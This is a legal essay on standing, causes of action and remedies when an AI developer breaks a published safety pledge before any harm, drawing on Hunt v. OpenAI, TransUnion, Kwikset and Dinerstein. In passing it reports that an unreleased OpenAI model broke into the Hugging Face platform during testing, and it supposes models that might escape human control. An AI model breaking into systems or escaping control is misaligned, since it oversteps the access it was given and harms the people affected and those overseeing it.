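# Standing, Injury and Remedies When an AI Safety Pledge Is Broken Before Any Harm

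## What a safety pledge is and what a court requires before it acts

A safety pledge is a public statement by an AI developer that it will do, or not do, specific things to prevent serious harm from its models. Most pledges are now in safety frameworks, published documents that set out danger thresholds and the safeguards the developer will apply when a model reaches them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish their own around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

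Developers sometimes break these pledges or are accused of breaking them. Usually nobody is harmed at the time, because the pledge concerned a rare disaster that has not happened. But courts act mostly for people who have lost something. Whether anyone can enforce a pledge before harm occurs depends partly on what the developer wrote and partly on rules about lawsuits that are much older than AI.

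### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical threshold. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI commits not to deploy High models "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized".

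Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a similar biological threshold and lists safeguards for it, including classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and block them), access controls for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the blocks. Anthropic's conditions for withholding a model are narrower than OpenAI's. The first applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures. Anthropic then promises to match those measures or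 wait.

A judge would treat these pledges very differently, even though they read alike. Some describe an act that someone can check. For example, Anthropic undertakes to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. Others set a standard and leave the developer to apply it. OpenAI's leadership, for example, decides whether risks are "sufficiently minimized" after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. A plaintiff who challenges that decision has to show more than disagreement with it.

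Some pledges depend on what rivals do. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Other statements are only goals. Anthropic describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments", and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes full safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) as an "aspirational north star". Companies also make statements of present fact, such as a report that a given safeguard is running today. These are not strictly pledges, but they may be the easiest to prove false.

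Vague wording makes a breach hard to identify. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on eight commitments that the White House had obtained from 2023 onwards. The text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers had to break it into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. The average score was 53% overall, but only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence of compliance, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. An outside plaintiff also has to rely mostly on public evidence, at least until a court orders the developer to hand over documents.

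A numerical threshold makes a pledge easier to check, but the company can still dispute whether the threshold applies. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a rule against deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test named MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on tracking by the Midas Project, a campaign group. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. OpenAI likewise relied on the wording of its framework when critics accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without a required safeguard.

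Developers can also change the text, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document" and issued five versions between February and July 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The narrower conditions described above have replaced that commitment. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework too. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had concluded its Astra model might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability, and that one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

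The order of events therefore matters. A developer that releases a model its pledge prohibits has broken the pledge, but if it weakens the pledge before the release, it has probably broken nothing, at least towards people who dealt with it only after the change. Breaching a developer's best-known safety document also does not always break the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it, but OpenAI (2026) and, by Gallagher's account, Anthropic have each written a separate document for legal compliance.

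### The three questions a court asks

A plaintiff who can prove a broken pledge still needs three separate things. The first is standing, which means that she in particular may bring the claim. The second is a cause of action, a rule of law that entitles her to relief if she proves her facts, for instance breach of contract or a statute against deceptive advertising. The third is a remedy the court can order, such as money or an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it.

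Suppose a landlord promises in a lease to fit smoke alarms but fits none, and there is no fire. The tenant has a claim in contract law because she paid rent for a flat with alarms and got one without. A court can award her the difference in rent or order the landlord to fit the alarms. If she has since moved out, she can still ask for the money, but a court will normally refuse to order the alarms fitted because that would no longer help her.

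The neighbour who shares her wall faces much the same risk of fire. A court may well accept that the danger is personal to him, but he has no contract with the landlord, so he needs some other law, such as a housing code that lets neighbours sue. If Congress passed a statute that let anyone sue a landlord who had fitted no alarms, a woman three thousand miles away would have a cause of action. She would still lose in federal court, because the missing alarms do not affect her.

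So a court can dismiss a case without deciding whether the landlord, or the developer, did anything wrong, as it does when the plaintiff lacks standing.

### Why federal and state courts differ

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court reads that limit as requiring three things of a plaintiff. She needs an injury in fact, which means harm that is concrete, personal to her, and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused that injury. The order she asks for must also be likely to cure or reduce the injury, a requirement called redressability. If the whole public has the same complaint, it is a generalized grievance and federal courts decline to hear it.

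She also has to meet the test separately for each remedy. A past overcharge supports a claim for money, but by itself it does not support an order about next year's model. Congress cannot waive these requirements. It can create a private right of action, which lets private parties sue when a statute is violated, but it cannot let someone with no injury sue in federal court.

Article III does not bind state courts, which follow their own constitutions. Many have still adopted a test close to the federal one. Others mainly ask whether a statute gives the plaintiff the right to sue, or make exceptions for questions of great public importance. Some state consumer statutes are stricter and allow private parties to sue only if they have lost money or property. The same complaint against the same developer can therefore fail in federal court and survive in state court.

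A developer sued in state court can often move the case to federal court, particularly if it is a large class action with plaintiffs from several states. But if the federal court then finds that nobody has standing, it usually sends the case back rather than dismissing it. A developer that argues nobody has been injured may therefore end up back in state court.

### The timing problem

A developer makes a safety pledge and then breaches it, for example by skipping a test or releasing a model without a safeguard. The breach raises the risk of a catastrophe. The catastrophe may follow, but in most cases one would expect the sequence to end with the raised risk.

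Before a catastrophe, nobody has fallen ill or lost property, so nobody can show a loss in the ordinary sense. At most, a customer can say that she paid for something she did not get. After a catastrophe, there are losses to claim, but a lawsuit may recover little. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies could pay for that. Many of the victims would be dead, and relatives who sued an insolvent developer would have to share whatever money was left.

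The threat of having to pay for damage normally gives a careless company a reason to take care. A developer that can lose no more than it owns has no financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount, while safeguards cost money today. Constantin reported that the monitoring OpenAI made compulsory in August 2026 for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% in computing overhead. A developer may also leave out a safeguard because it underestimates what its model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist said this was why the company had no monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face.

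Anyone who wants a court to act before harm occurs must also learn of the breach in time. Gallagher alleges that in February 2026 Google gave users an unannounced frontier model for seven days while citing safety tests of the model's predecessor. Google replied that its additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Whoever is right, a week is little time to find a lawyer and get a hearing.

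### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. It has pledged not to release any model above a certain danger threshold without a particular safeguard. It then releases such a model and leaves the safeguard out for a year. During that year, the omission adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of an event that would kill 100,000 of the country's 300 million residents. So far, the event has not happened.

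The developer takes in $200 million a month, or $2.4 billion over the year, which is $240 from each subscriber. The expected number of added deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die) is 10. Each resident's added chance of dying is 1/10,000 × 100,000/300,000,000, or 1 in 30 million. If the subscribers are all residents and run the same risk as everyone else, they bear a thirtieth of the danger, or a third of one expected death. This is awkward for the law because only the subscribers have a contract, and the rest of the expected deaths fall on people who have paid the developer nothing and have probably never heard of its pledge.

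If a court can act only after a catastrophe, the breach will have no consequence in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, because the added risk will cause no harm. In the remaining case, the court will act too late. Even at $1 million per death, a deliberately low figure, damages for 100,000 deaths would be $100 billion, more than forty years of the developer's subscription income.

The example favors plaintiffs by assuming that both sides agree on the probability. In a real court, each side would have its own experts, and the developer's would probably put the added risk at or near zero.

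There are four views on who should be able to act against this developer before any harm occurs. The first is that nobody should be able to take the developer to court, because a broken pledge without an injury is a matter for the market and politics. The second is that existing private law already reaches some breaches, chiefly on behalf of people who paid for the promised safety. The third is that enforcement should be left to public bodies, such as attorneys general and agencies, which can seek civil penalties (money paid to the state for breaking a law) whether or not anyone has been harmed. The fourth is that legislatures should pass statutes that let private parties sue over the breach itself. These views differ on whether a 1-in-30-million chance of death is an injury, what the missing safeguard was worth in money, and whether a judge can make the developer hold the model back.

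## The case that a broken pledge without injury does not belong in court

Someone can think that a broken pledge without injury does not belong in court and still believe that the danger is real and that the developer should have kept its word. The argument is that courts settle disputes between particular parties, while elected bodies decide how much risk a society will accept. A danger that everyone shares therefore looks like a question for elected bodies, even when it comes from a company's broken promise.

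### Why a shared danger may be a matter for politics

Holding back a powerful model deprives people of whatever it would have done for them and may let a foreign rival gain ground. A legislature is better placed than a judge to weigh these losses, because it can hear from everyone affected, write one rule for the whole industry and change it next year. A judge hears the evidence that two parties choose to present, and her order binds only the company in front of her. OpenAI made a similar point after Florida asked a judge in September 2026 to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Its spokesman said it would work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company", according to *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* in the Hindustan Times. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but a rule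 for one developer is a poor way to control a danger that several create.

It also matters who bears the risk, because courts do some of their most important work for people whom a majority would ignore. In the invented example, every resident, including the legislators and their children, bears the same added risk of 1 in 30 million, so nobody can vote to shift it onto somebody else. If voters know about the risk and still don't demand a law, they may have decided that the models are worth it.

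If an added risk of that size is enough for standing, 300 million people could sue, and opponents of the developer would need to win only one case. The judge most alarmed by AI could then in effect set policy for the country. Because most pledges are voluntary, developers could also respond by promising less. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their legal compliance documents separate from their better-known frameworks, which may reflect this kind of caution.

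On this view, customers and voters should punish a broken pledge. The argument is less convincing for customers, because the subscribers in the example bear only a thirtieth of the danger, and a subscriber who cancels to protect herself has no reason to consider the danger to everyone else. Voters bear the rest of the danger, but a few developers with billions of dollars at stake will probably lobby harder than millions of people who each face a tiny risk.

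Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in 2025 partly because his attempts at legislation had failed. For two years he had worked with state legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and require precautions before harm occurs. The bills died early, he wrote in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* in Scientific American, and he was not comfortable leaving the matter to "this president or this Congress". Someone who thinks a broken pledge without injury does not belong in court would answer that a failed bill is also a democratic result, and that legislatures do sometimes act, as California did with SB 53. Elections can also change the prospects for legislation. Democrats, who have stressed the need to regulate AI, won control of Congress in November 2026, according to *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* by Head Topics, a news aggregator.

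That answer works better against a plaintiff who wants a court to do what the legislature would not than against one who wants a company to keep its pledge. In the second case, the developer has already chosen a level of risk, and the judge only has to compare its conduct with its words. Whether she can do that without making policy depends largely on how the pledge is worded. She needs no opinion on AI policy to see that a promised report is late, but to rule on whether a risk is "sufficiently minimized", she has to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision the first view reserves for politics.

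### How the Supreme Court built the test

The Supreme Court has turned much of this argument into law through its reading of Article III. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), which set out the three elements of standing, a conservation group challenged a rule that freed American agencies from consulting about endangered species when they funded projects abroad. Two of its members had visited the animals' habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and meant to return "some day", but they had no definite plans, so the Court held that their injury was not imminent. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that this did not give the group standing. It reasoned that if Congress could turn everyone's interest in lawful government into an individual right, judges would take over the president's job of seeing that officials carry out the laws.

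*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made imminence harder to show. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would use a new surveillance law to intercept their calls to foreign contacts. The Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and it counted five things that would have to happen first, from officials targeting those contacts to the interception picking up the plaintiffs' own conversations. Some plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad to avoid using the telephone, but the Court refused to count this spending as an injury because it was based on fear of a hypothetical harm.

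A missing safeguard against biological weapons would injure a plaintiff only through a similar chain of events. Somebody would have to want a weapon, get help from the model that he could not get elsewhere, obtain the materials and carry out the attack, and the plaintiff would have to be among the victims. Courts sometimes accept a "substantial risk" of injury in place of near certainty, but in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2010) a federal appeals court found that a plaintiff who feared a particle collider would destroy the Earth had no standing.

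A company can also break a statute without injuring anyone in the constitutional sense. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a people-search website had wrongly described Thomas Robins as a married father with a graduate degree. He sued under a statute that requires such companies to take care that their information is accurate. The Court held that a breach of the statute was not enough without a concrete harm, meaning one that really existed. It suggested that a wrong zip code would hardly hurt anyone. It told the lower court to reconsider whether Robins had a concrete injury.

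*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied this idea to a class of 8,185 people. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had carelessly mislabeled their files as possible matches for a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It had sent the false reports of 1,853 of them to third parties, and the Court held that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but no outsider had seen it. The Court compared their position to that of someone defamed in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer, and summed up its rule as "No concrete harm, no standing." A risk of future harm could support an injunction if it was imminent and substantial, but a risk that had never come about did not by itself support damages.

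The developer in the invented example is in much the same position towards the public as TransUnion was towards the 6,332 class members. It did something wrong and the danger was real, but the year ended without any harm.

Justice Kagan, one of four dissenters in *TransUnion*, thought that the majority had the separation of powers backwards. Congress had decided that people should be able to sue over careless credit reporting, and five judges had overruled it. Her objection is a problem for the first view, because someone who wants elected bodies to decide about risk has trouble explaining why those bodies may not allow lawsuits over broken safety pledges. The majority answered that private plaintiffs are accountable to nobody, whereas voters can hold the executive branch responsible for the violations it chooses to pursue.

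A federal judge in New York applied the same rule to OpenAI in November 2024. Two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, accused OpenAI of breaking a copyright statute by removing identifying information from their articles. The judge dismissed the case because the sites had not alleged "any actual adverse effects" from the violation, according to *No Harm, No Standing (For Now)* by the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King. JURIST reported in *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024) that the judge also refused an injunction because the sites had shown no substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce their articles word for word.

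The plaintiffs in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) were in a similar position to an AI safety campaigner. Doctors who opposed abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug they neither prescribed nor took. All nine justices agreed that the doctors lacked standing. A moral or policy objection to what other people do is not a personal injury, and the Court did not want federal courts to serve the interests of "concerned bystanders". The doctors could not sue even if nobody else could. The medical groups in the case had spent money opposing the FDA, but the Court held that such spending does not give an organization standing.

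### What happened in Hunt v. OpenAI

Hunt filed his case in Hawaii's federal court on 6 May 2025, along with a motion for an immediate order against OpenAI. He replaced the complaint two weeks later, which made the motion moot. All five of his claims rested on state law. In three of them, he alleged that OpenAI's products were defectively designed, that OpenAI had been negligent in designing them and that it had failed to warn of their dangers. He also alleged public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the public holds in common. His last claim relied on Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which concerns the state's duty to protect natural resources.

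He wanted the judge to stop OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it could show that it had "comprehensive safety measures". In his article, he described these as measures OpenAI itself had said were needed, including its earlier commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research and the safety framework in an OpenAI publication about planning for artificial general intelligence. So he was partly suing over broken safety pledges. But he also asked for protocols to protect Hawaii's cultural and natural resources, and he cited no OpenAI document that had promised those.

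In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii granted OpenAI's June motion to dismiss on 17 September without a hearing. The judge first considered the harms Hunt had alleged, quoting eight passages from his complaint and stressing the uncertain word in each. Hunt had written that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. The other passages concerned tourism, the Hawaiian language, cultural practices, military infrastructure, misinformation and inequality. The judge held that these harms were too speculative to be "certainly impending" and too general to be concrete. OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries risks, but Hunt still had to show a sufficiently likely injury to himself.

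Hunt argued that his specialized knowledge and years of advocacy for AI safety gave him a personal stake. He cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that, he said, had granted standing to people with technical expertise and a long involvement in a public issue. The judge replied that a plaintiff in federal court has to meet the stricter federal test, and cited a 1988 appeals court decision that had rejected a man's "computer expertise" as a basis for standing. Hunt's expertise does not put him in more danger than his neighbors, though it may help him assess the danger better.

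The judge also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal judge in California had dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. The California judge accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". In that passage, the California judge was warning about what belongs in a complaint and did not rule on how likely a catastrophe must be before someone can sue.

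A plaintiff whose danger is personal can get a much quicker hearing. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend who would use ChatGPT to plan violence. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her attorney said this took less than one business day. She had not yet suffered the violence she feared, but she could say who threatened her and why she was the likely victim. She was also in state court, where Article III does not apply.

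### Why the existence of rivals counted against Hunt

OpenAI also argued that Hunt had not explained how banning it would cure the problem when similar companies could go on operating in Hawaii, an argument that could defeat even a plaintiff with a personal injury. Hunt had not alleged that OpenAI was the only company offering AI systems to the public, or that the other companies had adequate safeguards. He replied that OpenAI dominated the market and that an order against a major contributor should be enough, relying on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The judge agreed with OpenAI and distinguished that case because Congress had authorized the kind of challenge brought there.

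OpenAI's argument had some precedent. Four justices in *Lujan* had pointed out that an American agency supplied less than 10% of the funding for one of the foreign projects, which might well have gone ahead without that money. But if a court took the argument broadly, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each point to the others, and nobody could sue any of them. Each developer would become safer from a lawsuit as more of the others broke their pledges.

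Redressability doctrine does not require that result. The Supreme Court held in *Larson v. Valente* (1982) that an order need not relieve every injury a plaintiff has. Whether stopping one developer reduces the danger depends on how the danger arises. Suppose five developers each release a model that might escape human control, and each model independently adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a catastrophe. Stopping one of them cuts the total from about 5 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000, even if the other four go ahead.

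Suppose the danger comes from a terrorist who will use any model that helps him. If four rivals' models would help him just as readily, stopping one developer achieves almost nothing, and OpenAI's argument is good. But if the defendant is the only developer that left out a safeguard, stopping the defendant might remove nearly all the added danger. A plaintiff who can show that the defendant's model lacks a safeguard its rivals have is therefore much better placed than Hunt was.

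The order Hunt asked for weakened his case because it would have banned ChatGPT only in Hawaii. It would do little to protect the state from an engineered pandemic, even if OpenAI had no rivals, since someone in another state could still use ChatGPT to design a pathogen that reached Hawaii.

Plaintiffs can also sue the rivals together. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing and releasing new models, as Common Dreams reported in *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*. If the court granted that order, none of the five could argue that the other four would continue, though foreign developers still might.

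But suing all five companies makes the separation-of-powers problem worse. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, one of the four groups, said the groups were asking the court to "apply existing law", according to *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* in the Orlando Advocate. Even so, freezing five companies' research would be one of the largest policy decisions a trial judge could make.

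The groups also say they had to divert resources from other work, Head Topics reported. In federal court, *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* would be an obstacle to that claim, but California courts apply their own test. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that diverted staff time could give an organization standing under California's unfair competition law, the law the groups are using.

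### How far the ruling reaches

*Hunt* is one trial judge's decision and binds no other court. Hunt represented himself but got no leniency for it, because he is an attorney. A specialist legal team might have described a more definite injury, but money and expertise don't guarantee standing. In April 2026, the same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, dismissed a lawsuit in which the federal government had tried to stop Hawaii from suing fossil fuel companies. The order, *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026), granted a motion in which the state argued that the federal government lacked standing.

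A more important limit is the kind of harm Hunt alleged. None of the eight passages the judge quoted was about a model killing anyone, so the judge did not have to decide whether an added chance of death is an injury, or how large that chance would have to be.

The judge also faulted Hunt for not showing that the risks would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. Read literally, that requirement goes further than the Supreme Court has gone. In a footnote to *Spokeo*, the Court said that a widely shared injury can still be personal, as in a mass tort. If a factory poisons a whole town, each resident can sue over her own illness. A danger of death that 300 million people share might still be personal to each of them, if it is large and likely enough to count as an injury. So courts have a weaker reason to dismiss a case because everyone shares the danger than because the danger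 is remote.

OpenAI argued the broadest version of the first view, which would stop even an injured plaintiff. It said Hunt's complaints were policy issues that a court could not resolve without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests", according to *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) by MLex, a legal news service. This argument relied on the political question doctrine, which keeps courts out of matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or for which judges have no workable standard. The judge did not rule on this argument either, because the case already failed for lack of standing and an amended complaint might make the argument moot.

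The judge let Hunt try again on four of his five claims, all but the public trust claim, because he could "conceivably" plead a real injury. Hunt had argued that Hawaii's courts had "already established the exact legal framework" for his case, as MLex reported in *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025). The judge held that the public trust doctrine sets duties for the state and its agencies, so Hunt could not use it against a private company.

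He filed another amended complaint in October 2025 and again asked for an injunction. On 9 October, the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) by Mealey's, a litigation news service. OpenAI replied that possible future harms were not an injury and that an order against it alone would not cure them, as Mealey's reported in *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). Legal news coverage appears to contain no report of a ruling on the complaint or the injunction. The judge may well have ruled, since a request for urgent relief rarely waits a year.

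The September ruling also did not affect customers' claims. Hunt accused OpenAI of abandoning its public commitments, but none of his five claims was for breach of contract or false advertising. A customer who brings one of those claims can say she has already lost money.

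## The case that existing private law already reaches some broken pledges

A customer who paid for a safeguard and did not get it has lost money, whether or not a catastrophe follows. The second view holds that the right plaintiff is someone like her, who has already lost something other than safety and can sue under the ordinary law of faulty goods, broken contracts and misled investors.

### Buyers who paid for a safeguard

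California's consumer law matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered there. Its unfair competition law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a companion statute bans false advertising. Until 2004, anyone could sue under either law on behalf of the public. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which limits private lawsuits to people who have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property". In 2011, the California Supreme Court held in *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* that a buyer can meet that test even if the product works.

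Kwikset had sold locksets labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained screws or pins from Taiwan or parts assembled in Mexico. The buyers did not claim that the locks were defective or overpriced. A lower court concluded that they had lost nothing because they had received locks for their money. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a buyer who chose a lock for its label valued an American lock more than her money, but her money more than the lock she got. She therefore paid more than the lock was worth to her, and the excess was her loss. The court compared her to someone who buys a counterfeit Rolex that keeps perfect time.

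This reasoning fits a broken safety pledge well. Under *Kwikset*, a subscriber has lost money if she would not have subscribed without a promised safeguard against biological weapons, even though its absence makes the chatbot no worse at drafting emails and she may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Her reason for wanting the safeguard can be other people's safety. One of the court's examples was a fiancée who wants a conflict-free diamond because she does not wish to think of bloodshed when she looks at her ring.

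The likely obstacle is reliance. The plaintiff has to show that the false statement was an immediate cause of her purchase, though it need not be the only cause or the decisive one. The *Kwikset* plaintiffs each said they had read the label in the shop, but few people read a safety framework before they subscribe to a chatbot. A subscriber has a reasonable case if she saw an advertisement that repeated the pledge, but no case if she learned of the pledge only after subscribing.

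A pledge also differs from a label like "Made in U.S.A.," which describes the present and was false when the buyers read it. Because a pledge concerns the future, a developer that breaks one has not necessarily lied, and a plaintiff who alleges fraud usually has to show that the developer never meant to keep its word. Her case is easier if the developer dropped the safeguard but left the pledge on its website, because people who subscribed afterward read something that was already untrue.

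If she wins, she can recover at most the price premium, the extra amount she paid because of the promise. In the invented example, that is some part of the $240 she paid over the year, too little to justify hiring a lawyer on her own. She needs a class action, which her contract may forbid. Users of a free version paid no premium. Judges also have discretion over refunds. After the first trial in *Kwikset*, the judge found that the company had broken the law but refused to order refunds for consumers, partly because a refund program would have been expensive to run and many consumers had used their locks without complaint.

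### What a deceived buyer can stop

An injunction, which governs future conduct, would benefit the public more than a refund. But a federal court will grant one only to a plaintiff who faces a future injury, and a buyer who has discovered the deception seems unlikely to be deceived by it again. Some federal judges in California used to dismiss requests for injunctions for this reason.

The Ninth Circuit's *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark Corp* (2018) changed that in California and the other western states in the circuit. Jennifer Davidson had paid extra for wipes labeled "flushable" and noticed that they did not break up in the toilet bowl. She stopped using them but said she would buy flushable wipes from the company if it really made them. The judges called it a close question but decided that she could seek an injunction, because she still visited shops that sold the wipes and could not rely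 on the word "flushable."

Kimberly-Clark also argued that Davidson had to show damage to her pipes, but the Ninth Circuit held that the extra price she paid was injury enough. The promise was valuable to her because it protected her against blocked plumbing, but she could sue before any blockage. A subscriber who paid for a safeguard against a catastrophe is in the same position. If anything, she is less able than Davidson to check the product, because the only way to find out whether a model blocks requests for help with a pathogen is to make one, which would be unwise.

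Courts outside the Ninth Circuit may be less willing to grant injunctions. The Second, Third and Seventh Circuits have refused them to deceived buyers, although the Ninth Circuit distinguished those cases because none of the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that they intended to buy the product again. An AI subscriber should therefore allege, truthfully, that she would subscribe again if she could trust the pledge.

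Even then, the order would cover only the developer's words. Davidson wanted the court to stop Kimberly-Clark from using the word "flushable" until the wipes were flushable, and the company could have complied by printing new packages. The judge in *Kwikset* likewise banned the labels and let the company keep selling the locks. An AI developer under a similar order could restore the safeguard or delete the sentence that promised it. Deleting the sentence would cost much less, unless another law required the developer to keep it. The subscriber would then have an accurate description of the model, but the model would still be as dangerous as before.

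A plaintiff also has to describe her loss specifically. Google once asked users of Gmail, Chat and Meet to opt in to Gemini, its AI model. The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* alleged that the company later switched Gemini on by default, and that it "could have" gathered medical, financial and other sensitive information from their messages. In July 2026, a federal judge in California held that they had no standing because they did not identify any personal data that Gemini had actually accessed or used, according to Vivian Wen, a lawyer writing on the blog Inside Class Actions.

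A subscriber who complains that a model could help a terrorist would probably lose for the same reason. But if she complains that she paid for a safeguard that was missing, her complaint is about something that has already happened. The judge also refused an injunction, partly because the users could remove any future risk by switching Gemini off. That reason would not apply to a dangerous model, since a subscriber who cancels her account is still exposed to what other people do with the model.

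### Business customers and the dispute over bare breach

A bank that buys access to a model for its staff can negotiate to have the pledge written into the contract. It then has to prove only that the developer made a promise and broke it, not that the developer deceived anyone. The pledge does need to be in the contract, because business agreements often state that the signed document is the whole agreement, which makes it hard to rely on a framework the developer published elsewhere.

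If the bank has lost nothing because of the missing safeguard, a federal court may still dismiss its suit. The Seventh Circuit's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023) is the leading decision on that side. Dinerstein had twice stayed at the University of Chicago's hospital, which told patients that it would get their written permission before selling their medical information. The university later gave Google several years of patient records, with direct identifiers such as names removed, to train software that would predict patients' needs, and received a license to use the software in return. Dinerstein sued for breach of contract, among other things. He did not claim that Google had identified him, and Google had agreed not to try.

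Dinerstein argued that he had overpaid for his care because the price included confidentiality. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this implausible because the hospital had not charged a separate fee for confidentiality. It was also reluctant to extend the overpayment theory beyond defective products. AI developers do not charge a separate fee for safety either. Dinerstein also pointed to the value of the software license, but the court replied that a plaintiff must show his own loss, not just the defendant's gain. By the same logic, a customer would not have standing simply because a developer saved money by leaving out a safeguard.

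The overpayment theory has done better elsewhere. In *Carlsen v. GameStop* (2016), the Eighth Circuit accepted that a subscriber to a digital magazine had suffered a financial injury if he received less privacy protection than he had paid for. He still lost, because the company's privacy policy did not cover the information at issue. His claim looks a lot like an AI subscriber's, both in the injury and in its dependence on the exact wording of the promise.

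Dinerstein's last argument was that a breach of contract is an injury in itself. Courts in England and America had long awarded nominal damages, a token sum, to people who proved a breach but no loss. The Seventh Circuit accepted that history but rejected the argument. It read *TransUnion* to require every federal plaintiff to show a factual harm as well as a legal wrong, whether the right comes from a statute or a contract. The court quoted Hessick (2021), who had noticed in *Standing and Contracts* that the Supreme Court's reasoning about statutes led to this result and thought it raised serious questions about contract lawsuits in federal court.

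Garmisa (2024) reported in the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin that two trial judges, one in New York and one in the District of Columbia, had rejected the Seventh Circuit's approach within seven weeks of each other. Crisham (2024), in *Is Modern Standing Doctrine Just Calvinball?*, wrote that the judges had "repeatedly found refuge" in their own reading of three recent Supreme Court cases on standing. The history also favors the critics, even as told in *"Concrete Harm" or Wet Cement?* (Bryant 2026), which agrees with the Seventh Circuit about the result. In 1939 the Supreme Court listed a right "arising out of contract" among the legal rights whose violation allowed a person to sue. It introduced injury in fact only in 1970, as an additional way into court for companies that had no such right but faced new competition from banks. The Seventh Circuit now relies on the absence of such an injury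 to turn away people who do have contract rights.

*TransUnion* contains broad language that supports the Seventh Circuit, but the Supreme Court was deciding a statutory claim and did not consider private contracts. The concern behind the standing rules also fits contract claims poorly. A bank that sues over a promise it negotiated is not asking a judge to supervise the AI industry, and nobody else can bring the same claim.

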